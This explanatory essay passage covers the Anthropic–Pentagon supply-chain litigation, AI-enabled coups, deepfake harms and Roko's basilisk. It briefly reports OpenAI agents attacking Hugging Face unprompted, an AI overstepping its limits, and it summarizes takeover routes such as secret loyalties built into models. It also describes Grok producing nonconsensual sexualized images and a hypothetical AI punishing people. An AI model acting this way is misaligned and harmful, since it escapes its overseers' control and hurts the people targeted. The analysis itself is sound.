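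In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that Anthropic couldn't see, change or shut off a model once the military had it, and that the department and its cloud providers tested each new model before using it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other black-box models, so its only reason for treating Anthropic differently was distrust of the company.

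Lin found that the government hadn't behaved as if it feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply the product he later called a risk. The day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. Agencies later discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. She also held that it had denied Anthropic a fair process and gone beyond what the supply-chain law allowed. But she stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

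On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the Pentagon, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. The case concerned the department's use of a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, so the decision didn't overturn Lin's. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority found "ample support" for the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that balancing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility, and that Hegseth had broken neither the 2018 law nor the Constitution.

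On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree, but the request was still pending on November 20.

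The two courts disagreed partly about how far judges should trust the government on national security. Lin examined whether officials believed their own explanation, and her evidence that they didn't is strong. The D.C. Circuit gave much more weight to the secretary's right to judge the risk, which is also a serious concern because judges know less than the military about what it needs in a war. Even if a government has good reasons to stop depending on a supplier, it may try to ruin that supplier for bad reasons.

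The California order contains no finding that the Pentagon planned mass surveillance of Americans, and the department always said it wanted only lawful uses. But the dispute suggests that a company's contract is poor protection against state misuse. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its limits, and Hegseth told the company that he had many other vendors who had never raised its concerns. The Pentagon has a good argument that elected officials should set the rules, but this means Congress has to decide which kinds of AI surveillance are lawful.

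### AI in war

Armed forces already use AI in operations. The Pentagon began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports that the US military has also confirmed using such tools in that conflict and said that humans make the final decisions.

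Governments are still arguing over weapons that find and attack targets with little or no human oversight. On November 21, 2026, 128 states at a UN conference agreed to spend two years drafting an international instrument on these weapons, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but others, including the United States, Russia and Israel, opposed them. The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's opposition weakened the outcome.

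Even binding rules on autonomous weapons might not protect people from their own governments. The talks on these rules take place under a treaty on conventional weapons that covers international and civil wars but not riots and other internal disturbances. Unless the drafters extend the rules to such disturbances, a government could accept limits on autonomous weapons in war and still use them against protesters at home.

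### From repression to permanent rule

All the repression described so far has needed many people to carry it out, and those people can refuse. In October 1989 East German security forces let about 70,000 demonstrators march through Leipzig, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. In August 1991 hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but elite troops wouldn't storm the parliament building and the coup collapsed within days. Even a dictator has to keep enough soldiers and officials loyal, which limits what he can do.

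A government that used AI to remove this limit might be able to stay in power indefinitely. This claim rests on forecasts and argument, not on past events. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that if AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group could seize power with little help from others. This is one form of AI-enabled takeover, the seizure or permanent entrenchment of power by a small group using AI.

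Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Somebody at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into a model, and a government that didn't know about it might then install the model throughout its armed forces. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup, develop weapons and break into their opponents' computers. A democracy could fall in any of these ways, and the plotters could be company executives as well as politicians.

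This could happen only if AI could do the work of repression. The best evidence so far comes from the Chinese police. Beraja and colleagues found that departments hired fewer officers in the year after they bought face recognition, which suggests that AI can replace some of the people who carry out repression. But a larger share of the new hires had desk jobs, because people had to process the system's output. A program that recognizes faces is also far from being able to clear a square or guard a prison.

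Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's argument applies even if a ruler still needs some loyal people. A ruler who needs 5,000 of them instead of 500,000 can choose them much more carefully, pay them much better, and more easily replace anyone who refuses an order. So AI could make a government harder to remove well before AI could run a country by itself.

A dictator would also need the AI to obey him. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to, and he would have as much reason as anyone else to worry about an AI army that acted without orders. Success at alignment would therefore help him, unless researchers also made AI refuse some orders.

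The group that seized power would then need a lasting advantage. If its opponents had similar systems, they could use them to organize, expose plots and defend their computers. This is why Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry so much about a few people having exclusive access to the best AI. A government that restricts dangerous models to a few approved users may make cyberattacks less likely but worsen this problem.

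Staying in power forever is harder than seizing it. Dictatorships have ended because the ruler died, the economy collapsed, another country invaded or the ruler's allies turned on one another. Obedient AI might help with some of these, for example by monitoring the ruler's allies and enforcing his instructions after his death. It is much less clear how it would protect him from a stronger foreign power with its own AI. There is some evidence that AI helps governments suppress protests, but none yet that it can protect a regime from everything else that brings regimes down.

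Some precautions make sense even if permanent rule is unlikely. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want independent experts to check AI models for secret loyalties, and they want military AI to follow the law and refuse to take part in a coup. Soldiers are also supposed to refuse illegal orders, so requiring this of AI is less radical than it may sound. But Hegseth's objection to Anthropic's limits would also apply here. Somebody would have to decide in advance which orders the system should refuse, and a system that wrongly refused an order in battle could get people killed.

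## What harm deepfakes have done

Unlike state repression, deepfakes can be the work of one person, even a teenager with a phone targeting a classmate. People blame deepfakes for sexual images made without consent, for fraud, for misleading voters, and for a loss of trust in genuine recordings. The evidence is much stronger for some of these harms than for others. Researchers have counted millions of sexual images, but nobody has shown that a deepfake changed the result of an election.

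### How the technology works

The first videos that people called deepfakes, in 2017, put one person's face on another's body. To put an actress's face on a performer in a pornographic film, someone trains a program on many pictures of both women. An encoder in the program compresses each face into a list of numbers. Because the same encoder handles both women, it mostly records things their faces share, such as expression, angle and lighting. Two decoders, one for each woman, learn to turn the numbers back into faces. The maker then runs the performer's face from each frame through the encoder and the actress's decoder, which draws the actress with the performer's expression.

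Most image generators now use a different method called diffusion. Developers add random noise to captioned pictures and train a model to remove it. The model can then make a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time, guided by a description. It can also keep most of a photograph and regenerate one part, such as a woman's clothes. The model has no information about her body, so it generates a plausible one and leaves her face unchanged. Text-to-video models apply the method to a whole clip at once, which helps a face stay the same from one frame to the next.

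To clone a voice, a program trained on thousands of speakers summarizes the sound of one person's voice as a list of numbers. A second program uses the list to read any text aloud in that voice. In 2023 Microsoft researchers showed that a three-second recording could be enough to clone a voice.

Skilled editors could fake photographs long before deepfakes, but faking now takes much less skill, time and material, and a failed attempt wastes almost no effort. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook data engineer, made this point about propaganda in *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. She said people can keep changing a post slightly until some version gets past a platform's moderators.

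### Sexual images

Pornography has dominated deepfakes from the start. In 2019 the company Deeptrace found 14,678 deepfake videos online, and 96 percent of them were pornographic.

The largest known episode began at the end of 2025 on the social network X. Elon Musk's company xAI owned X and made Grok, a chatbot that altered photos on request through a public account there. On December 31, Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Many users then asked Grok to undress women and children in real photos, and it posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with about 312,000 in the nine days before.

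Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 of these images through two AI models, one to find pictures of women and one to detect which pictures were sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and classified 12,995 as sexualized, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That implies about three million in total. CCDH's estimate is higher partly because it included men and children.

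CCDH found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample and estimated a total of about 23,000. Because the estimate is based on only 101 cases, sampling error means the true total could easily be anywhere from 19,000 to 28,000, even if CCDH classified every image correctly.

We can't tell from these numbers how many people Grok's users victimized. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* points out that CCDH counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualized, and that it didn't examine the original photos or the users' requests, or determine who had consented. But if only a tenth of the 1.8 million images showed real women who hadn't agreed, that would still be 180,000 images in nine days. By comparison, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

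On January 8, X limited Grok's image generation on its platform to users who paid for some premium features, and the number of images fell significantly. Much of the harm seems to have depended on how easy one company had made it to generate them. The following week, X said it would also block requests to put real people in revealing clothes. The new limits didn't cover Grok's separate app, which reportedly still generated images that undressed people, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

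Surveys give a better estimate of the number of victims. Rebecca Umbach and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries before the Grok episode, and 2.2 percent said they had been victims of sexual deepfakes. The child protection group Thorn surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 and found that about 6 percent had been victims, while about one in eight knew somebody who had. The surveys asked different age groups different questions, so comparing them can't show a trend. Both probably miss people who don't know a fake of them exists.

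The best long-running source on deepfakes of children is the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and gets it removed. Its analysts found 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. The count depends on where they look, but better searching alone is unlikely to explain such a large rise.

A sexual deepfake can do harm without fooling anybody. If a boy passes around a fake nude of a girl in his class, she still has to go to school with people who have seen it, even if everyone knows it's fake. This makes the harm easier to show than in elections, because it doesn't depend on whether the picture changed what viewers believe.

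### Getting the images removed

In May 2025 President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes. The maximum prison sentence is two years, or three if the victim is a child. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image, and known copies of it, within 48 hours of a valid request.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, enforces the 48-hour rule and sent warning letters to a dozen websites around the time the rule took effect. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explained how victims can complain about a platform that misses the deadline. Federal prosecutors have used the criminal part of the law more actively, though Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump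 DOJ* (2026) relays a report raising serious questions about the cases.

Civil liberties groups worry about the deadline. A platform can be penalized for leaving an image up but not for removing a lawful one in good faith, so its safest policy is to remove almost anything someone complains about. A slower process would protect more lawful speech but give a fake nude more time to spread.

The Act deals with publishing, so it does little about a person who makes a deepfake and keeps it. Minnesota banned "nudification" technology itself, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block the law. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, thinks people should shun these apps and those who use them, but that the law is so broad it is pretty clearly unconstitutional. Legislators face a real difficulty, because a program that can add clothing to a person in a photo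 can usually remove it too.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, with fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide revenue. In January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's image features before giving them to users. A 2024 directive also gives member states until June 2027 to criminalize sharing sexual deepfakes without consent.

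Regulators also need to know what is on a platform. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh writes that X blocked AlgorithmWatch, where he works, from researching AI-generated sexual images. He says the problem on X goes much further than Grok.

### Fraud

Official fraud figures don't show how much fraud involves deepfakes. In 2024 people reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, including about $6.6 billion from investment fraud and about $2.8 billion from business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to get a payment. These categories are based on the type of scam, not the tools used. A criminal can pose as a chief executive with a cloned voice or a plain email, and the victim may never find out whether a voice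 was real.

Individual cases can show that a deepfake mattered. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million to criminals. The employee had suspected that the first message, supposedly from the chief financial officer, was a scam, but dropped those doubts after a video call with people who looked and sounded like colleagues and were all fake. Without the call, the employee might not have sent the money.

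Cases this clear are rare, and they don't show how common deepfake fraud is. Arup's loss was one of the largest publicly known from a deepfake, and it was less than 1 percent of what people reported losing to business email compromise that year.

Some scams that used deepfakes would have worked without them, so the total losses from these scams would overstate the losses deepfakes caused. Suppose criminals call 100 people in a relative's cloned voice, and four people send money. If three of the four would also have paid an ordinary impostor who blamed a bad phone line for sounding different, the cloning caused only one of the losses. Banks or police forces could estimate the effect of cloning by making harmless test calls to volunteers, using a cloned voice for some and an ordinary impostor for others.

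The share will probably grow. Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid found that people who heard a real voice and its clone judged them to be the same person about 80 percent of the time. Scammers also put fake celebrities in advertisements for worthless investments. The FTC is considering action against platforms' ad optimization, which may help impersonation scams reach more people.

### Elections before 2026

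The 2024 US presidential election was supposed to be the "first AI election", according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026). In one alarming incident that January, a political consultant arranged for thousands of New Hampshire voters to get a call in a clone of President Biden's voice, urging them not to vote in the primary.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan studied 78 uses of AI in elections that the magazine *WIRED* had collected that year, and found no deceptive intent in 39 of them. For example, an American candidate with laryngitis typed his answers and had a clone of his voice read them to voters. In the deceptive cases, they argued, people could have made similar content without AI by hiring an actor or a video editor, usually for a modest sum.

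Their study is good evidence that counting "election deepfakes" exaggerates the number of attempts to fool voters. It's weaker evidence about the effects of deepfakes, because the cases came from a journalists' list, which would miss a fake that spread only through private messages. Kapoor and Narayanan also didn't measure whether anybody changed their vote. And if AI makes a deception much cheaper, people may attempt it more often, even though it was possible without AI.

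The false video of Catherine Connolly withdrawing in 2025 was a more serious attempt, since voters who believed it might have stayed home or chosen someone else. She won with about 63 percent of the vote, but the video might have reduced her vote, and a similar one could matter in a close race.

### The 2026 midterms

American campaigns started using AI on a large scale in 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the 2024 campaigns. By early September 2026 it had identified at least 164 ads and $80 million in spending (*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). By October 11 the count had reached 220 ads and $137 million. After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) put the total at $187 million, with 90 percent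 of the ads from Republican-affiliated groups.

Some of the ads showed opponents saying or doing things they never did. Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, ran one in which a fake James Talarico, his Democratic opponent, writes in a Bible with a crayon and gives an invented speech about God and gender. Another ad showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at cards with slogans such as "Death to America".

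The total includes much material that isn't deceptive. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that campaigns used AI for anything from a generic handshake to a candidate's likeness. Many viewers would also recognize a man with a crayon in his Bible as a cartoonish attack. But more than 70 percent of the ads didn't disclose that they used AI, and the Wesleyan Media Project thinks its count is almost certainly too low because AI is hard to spot.

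The $187 million is less than 2 percent of the about $10.8 billion that AdImpact, which tracks spending on political ads, projected in 2025 that the midterm campaigns would spend. Campaigns would probably have spent much of the money on other attack ads. To find out what AI added, we would have to know whether the deepfake of Talarico hurt him more than an ordinary ad with an actor and a sinister voice-over would have.

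Travis Ridout, one of the Wesleyan Media Project's directors, thinks AI ads can influence even people who recognize them as AI. Experiments by Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky support him. Participants watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing, and many who had been warned that the video was fake still relied on it when judging the person's guilt. Requiring labels on AI ads would therefore help voters less than one might hope.

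*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) notes that no federal law governs the use of AI in American elections, so rules vary by state. Talarico has tried to ban misleading political deepfakes through legislation. Any such ban has to account for satire, which often makes politicians say ridiculous things.

### State influence campaigns

Governments also misuse AI to influence people in other countries. In two of the best recent examples, one Iranian and one Russian, they relied more on invented people and organizations than on fake videos. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes both operations, which had used ChatGPT.

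The Iranian operatives invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the articles appeared in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Governments could already pay writers to do this, but AI lets them produce fluent English articles for seven invented reporters without hiring anyone to write them.

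The Russian operation ran a fake research organization in Latin America called the Social Research Center. In *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, Antoniuk (2026) reports that the operation mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation, though it also seems to have tried to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents. But much of what the center published was original research by local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

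These operations fooled editors and employees. It is much harder to find out how many readers they persuaded, and a propaganda unit has reason to exaggerate its influence when it reports to its superiors. OpenAI can see only what people do with its own products, so a government that runs a freely available model on its own computers wouldn't show up in OpenAI's reports.

### Doubt about genuine recordings

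People can also wrongly reject a real recording. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a person gains by dismissing a genuine recording as fake. In September 2025 a video showed someone throwing a bag out of a White House window. A White House official explained it as maintenance work, but President Trump later said the video was probably AI. He added that if something really bad happened, maybe he would have to just blame AI.

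Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether such claims work in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults between 2020 and 2022. Participants learned about a real scandal involving a politician, such as an offensive remark. The researchers then randomly assigned them different responses from the politician. In some, he falsely called the story misinformation and either stressed that nobody can tell what's true anymore or accused his opponents of trying to bring him down. In others, he apologized or said nothing.

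When participants read about the scandal, both kinds of false claim raised support for the politician, including among people from the other party, and raised it more than apologizing or staying silent did. When participants watched a video of the scandal, the false claims mostly made no clear difference. The experiments therefore showed a liar's dividend for written reports, while the worry about deepfakes mainly concerns recordings.

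These results are only partly reassuring. The last experiment took place before most people had seen a convincing AI video, and a politician who says "that's a deepfake" is more believable now. The participants also heard the denial only once, in a survey, whereas a real politician can repeat it for weeks with the help of friendly journalists. The experiments would be easy to repeat, and a larger effect for video would be good evidence that deepfakes have weakened trust in recordings.

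In an earlier experiment, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed British participants versions of a deepfake in which Barack Obama insults Donald Trump. The deceptive versions left people more uncertain about what they had seen, though no more likely to be misled, and people who felt uncertain trusted news on social media less. Ridout similarly worries that American voters may decide not to believe anything because they can't tell what's true. Election officials are worried too. They consider trust their most valuable asset, according to Bode and Groome, and they can't control what other people generate about their work.

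### How well people and software detect deepfakes

People are bad at spotting deepfakes. Alexander Diel and colleagues combined the results of 56 papers with about 86,000 participants and found an average accuracy of 55.5 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. The range of uncertainty included 50, so the results don't clearly show that people do better than chance. Most of the fakes in these studies came from older generators, and fakes from newer generators are probably harder to spot.

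Detection software does well on the fakes its developers trained it on and much worse on new ones. Deepfake-Eval-2024 tested freely available detectors on fakes that people had shared in 2024, and the detectors' performance fell by about half compared with earlier tests. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, found in 2026 that most popular chatbots couldn't identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when the chatbots had made the material themselves.

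When fakes are rare, even a very good detector can flag more real videos than fake ones. Police would have the same problem trying to pick out a few protest organizers in a large population. Suppose one video in 1,000 is fake, and a detector is right 95 percent of the time about both real and fake videos. Out of 100,000 videos, 100 are fake, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 5 percent of the 99,900 real ones, which is 4,995. Of the 5,090 videos it flags, only 95, or about 2 percent, are fake.

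The same detector is far more useful to a fact-checker who looks only at suspicious videos. If half of those videos are fake, 95 percent of the ones it flags will be fake. A platform could therefore use a detector to choose videos for a person to examine, but it would be a mistake to delete everything the detector flags.

Such errors could also help liars. Suppose a politician wants to discredit a genuine video. A detector like this has a 5 percent chance of wrongly calling it fake. If he tries ten detectors whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one calls the video fake is about 40 percent.

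Another approach is to record where a picture came from. A camera can attach a digital signature to a photo, and an AI company can put an invisible mark in everything its model makes. The EU's AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated content so that software can recognize it, and requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue. The law as passed in 2024 set these duties to begin on August 2, 2026, so regulators have had little time to enforce them. Marks will help most with people who aren't trying to hide anything, because a propagandist can use a model that adds no mark. Many genuine photos will also have no signature for years.

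### Whether the fears outrun the effects

In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. There was already far more false material online than anybody could read, so adding to it needn't mean that people see or believe more. Most people see little of it, and those who see a lot often go looking for it. People who badly want to believe a false claim, such as that an election was stolen, don't need a high-quality video to believe it.

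Experiments give this view a good deal of support. Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger found that deepfakes convinced nearly half of their participants that a politician had been in a scandal that never happened, but text and audio versions of the same story did about as well. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck ran 59 experiments on political ads, most of them from the 2016 presidential campaign, and found that an ad changed opinions of a candidate by an average of about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. If deepfakes persuade people about as well as other media do, their effects should be small too.

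Critics reply that these studies mostly test one item at a time, but the damage may come from seeing many. Psychologists have found that people are somewhat more likely to believe a false headline if they have seen it before. The average effect can also be small even when a few people are strongly affected, and that is sometimes enough to decide an election or start a riot.

The harm deepfakes do to a candidate depends heavily on how long their effects last. Suppose each deepfake lowers a voter's opinion of a candidate by 0.1 points on a 100-point scale, and she sees one every week for a year. If the effects are permanent, they add up to 5.2 points. If half of the accumulated effect wears off each week, the total never exceeds 0.2 points. Measuring opinions only once, just after a video ends, can't show how quickly the effect fades.

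In a large experiment on repeated exposure to political ads, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues worked with Meta to remove the ads from the feeds of randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users for the six weeks before the 2020 election. They found no detectable effect on turnout, on opinions of the candidates or on whether people thought the election was legitimate. This counts against the idea that small effects of online ads quickly add up, but few of the ads would have been deepfakes, and six weeks may be too short to reduce trust in recordings.

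An effect can also be too small to detect and still matter. An experiment needs about 40,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-point change in how people vote, and about 160,000 to detect a half-point change. Some elections are decided by less than half a point. So the present evidence can rule out that deepfakes routinely swing large numbers of voters, but it can't show that they have never decided a close race.

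I think the skeptics have the stronger case on persuasion so far, but the question of trust is much more open because almost nobody has measured trust in recordings the same way for long enough. Neither argument applies to sexual images or fraud, where the harm doesn't depend on changing public opinion.

### What would settle the election question

The most useful experiment would compare an AI ad with an ordinary attack ad that makes the same accusation. A campaign would randomly assign areas to see the AI ad, the ordinary ad or neither. Researchers would then survey voters in each area for several weeks and compare the election results. If the two ads had the same effect, AI would have made attack ads cheaper but no more persuasive.

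In 2006 Rick Perry's campaign for governor of Texas let political scientists decide at random where and when to run about $2 million worth of its advertising. They found that the television ads had a large effect on voters' preferences, but most of it disappeared within about a week. If the effects of AI ads fade as quickly, the ads that run in the last few days before the election will matter most, and opponents will have little time to answer them.

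Researchers could study the fakes that other people make, if platforms gave them records of who saw each one and when, since it would be unethical to run an experiment that showed a fake video of a candidate withdrawing to people at random. Platforms sometimes remove a fake sooner in one place than in another for reasons unrelated to politics, such as which moderators were on duty. With enough such cases, researchers could check whether the places that saw the fakes for longer voted differently from what earlier polls had suggested. They would need records of fakes that failed as well as those that made the news, since famous cases are likely to be the ones that spread best.

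Platforms already have most of these records. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to request such data from the largest platforms, but no federal law in the United States does the same.

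## The argument that a future AI would punish simulated people

Roko's basilisk rests on argument alone, so assessing it means checking the argument's steps. In the original post, written in July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko argued against the kind of AI that Yudkowsky had proposed, using Yudkowsky's own ideas about rational decisions. Many accounts wrongly describe the post as a kind of extortion, meant to frighten readers into paying for the creation of a powerful AI.

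### Newcomb's problem

In 1960, the physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known puzzle behind those ideas. A player faces two boxes. A clear one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1 million or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. The day before, a highly accurate predictor guessed what she would do. It put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected her to take both. Nothing she does now can change what the boxes hold.

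Causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes, recommends taking both boxes. Whatever the opaque box holds, a player who takes both gets $1,000 more than from the opaque box alone. But if the being is right 99 percent of the time, players who take only the opaque box win $990,000 on average, while players who take both win $11,000. Taking only the opaque box wins more on average as long as the being guesses right more than 50.05 percent of the time.

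People can take one box without believing that they are changing the past. Suppose the being makes its guess by running an exact copy of the player's mind and watching what the copy chooses. The copy and the player reason identically, so they make the same choice. In effect, the player is making one decision in two places, and she does best if that decision is to take one box.

The same reasoning applies to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In a version from the Alignment Forum's wiki article on the basilisk, each gets $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Under causal decision theory, each player should defect, since that pays more whatever the other player does. But if the players are exact copies of each other, they will make the same move, so either both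 get $10 or both get $1.

Under Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, the copies should cooperate. The theory was never complete. RationalWiki, a site hostile to LessWrong, notes in its article *Roko's basilisk* that he put off the formal version in his 120-page paper on the theory. The general idea has still attracted serious work. Caspar Oesterheld argues that if we take into account the values of similar reasoners elsewhere in the universe, it becomes more likely that they do the same for us, even though we never communicate with them.

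If people can make deals this way, perhaps they can also make threats. Suppose Bob is a computer program that will run long after Alice is dead. Alice has a full copy of Bob's code and can see that he will do things she would like if she leaves him a large sum of money, and things she would hate if she doesn't. Bob doesn't exist yet and sends her no message, but if she is certain that he will exist, she has a reason to leave the money. This is an acausal threat, meant to work because the threatened party predicts it.

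If Bob followed causal decision theory, Alice could tell from his code that he wouldn't punish her, because by the time he runs, punishing her can't change what she chose. If he instead followed a theory like Yudkowsky's, he might carry out the threat. Alice has a working model of him in her head, so his decision is linked to her prediction of it, as the player's choice is linked to her copy's.

### What Roko argued

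Roko applied this to the AI that Yudkowsky hoped somebody would build. That AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer, which Yudkowsky called humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, and then act on it.

More than 150,000 people die every day, and such an AI might have saved many of them, so it would have a strong moral reason to want to exist sooner. Roko suggested that it might therefore have committed itself to punishing people who knew about existential risks but gave less than all their disposable income to reducing them. People who expected the punishment would give more, and the AI would arrive earlier.

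On this account, most people had nothing to fear. Those who had never thought about the subject could enjoy the AI's world, because no threat could have influenced them. The people in danger were donors, perhaps the less generous half of them, and especially those who had thought about this argument. Roko said this would be unjust in a way he considered typical of utilitarian reasoning.

The argument, in the form that became famous, needs six premises:

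1. Somebody builds an extremely powerful AI that is otherwise benevolent.
2. The AI can simulate people from its past, including people who have died.
3. What happens to a simulation matters to the original person as if it were happening to her.
4. People alive today can predict that the AI will punish those who don't help.
5. The prediction makes them help more than they otherwise would.
6. The AI carries out the punishment, even though nobody can change their past conduct by then.

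Roko's post suggested a strange way for worried donors to avoid punishment. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, everything that can happen does happen in some branch of reality. A donor could buy a lottery ticket and commit to giving away any winnings, and in some branch a version of the donor would win and give away all the money.

Roko's more important conclusion, which he gave in the comments, was that Yudkowsky's institute should change its plan to an AI that couldn't punish people who were trying to reduce existential risks. Another user had objected that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates, not more donations. According to Rob Bensinger's *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015), Roko answered, "Right, and I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks." RationalWiki, which is not sympathetic to anyone involved, records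 the same proposal.

Bensinger thinks later writers mistook a conditional statement for a recommendation. Roko was saying that if an AI were built to this design, the result would be torture, which is a reason to choose another design.

Yudkowsky answered that the chance of a friendly AI torturing people for not helping it was about zero, and that if he had ever expected a particular design to do so, he would have built a different one. Torture and blackmail are contrary to what most people value, so an AI meant to act on those values would have failed if it used them. Roko could reply that people do accept some terrible things for a good enough cause, and that nobody knew how to make sure an AI would weigh such things as we would. That is a fair warning to anyone who designs an AI to maximize total welfare, but it doesn't show that a benevolent AI would punish anybody, because the punishment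 would also have to achieve something.

### Why the threat pays only if people give in

Suppose the problem is a simple game in which the AI gains 100 points if one person helps it arrive sooner, and loses 1 point in computing power if it punishes one simulated person. The person loses 10 points by helping and would lose 1,000 if punished, so she helps only if a threat persuades her to. The results depend on the AI's policy and on what kind of person she is.

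| | She gives in to threats | She never gives in |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI punishes people who don't help** | AI +100, person −10 | AI −1, person −1,000 |
| **The AI never punishes** | AI 0, person 0 | AI 0, person 0 |

Once the AI exists, whether she helped is a fact about the past that punishment can't change. Punishing her would lose the AI 1 point and gain it nothing, so an AI that follows causal decision theory won't do it. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, an anonymous LessWrong post from April 2026, suggests that a superintelligence could make this small loss even smaller by carrying out the threat in only a few possible worlds. An AI that follows causal decision theory still wouldn't punish her, because it would gain nothing in return for the loss.

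Now suppose the AI chooses among policies, as in Newcomb's problem, and takes into account how people's predictions of its policy affect the outcome. If a person would give in to threats, a policy of punishing her gains the AI 100 points and a policy of never punishing gains it nothing. If she would never give in, a policy of punishing loses the AI one point. The AI therefore benefits only from threatening people who would give in. She ends up with −10 points if she would give in and 0 if she wouldn't.

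If the AI and the people it threatens predict each other perfectly, the AI has no reason to punish anyone. Those who give in have already helped, and threatening those who would refuse anyway achieves nothing. Refusing looks reckless to someone who already imagines herself in the square marked −1,000 because she assumes the AI will punish her.

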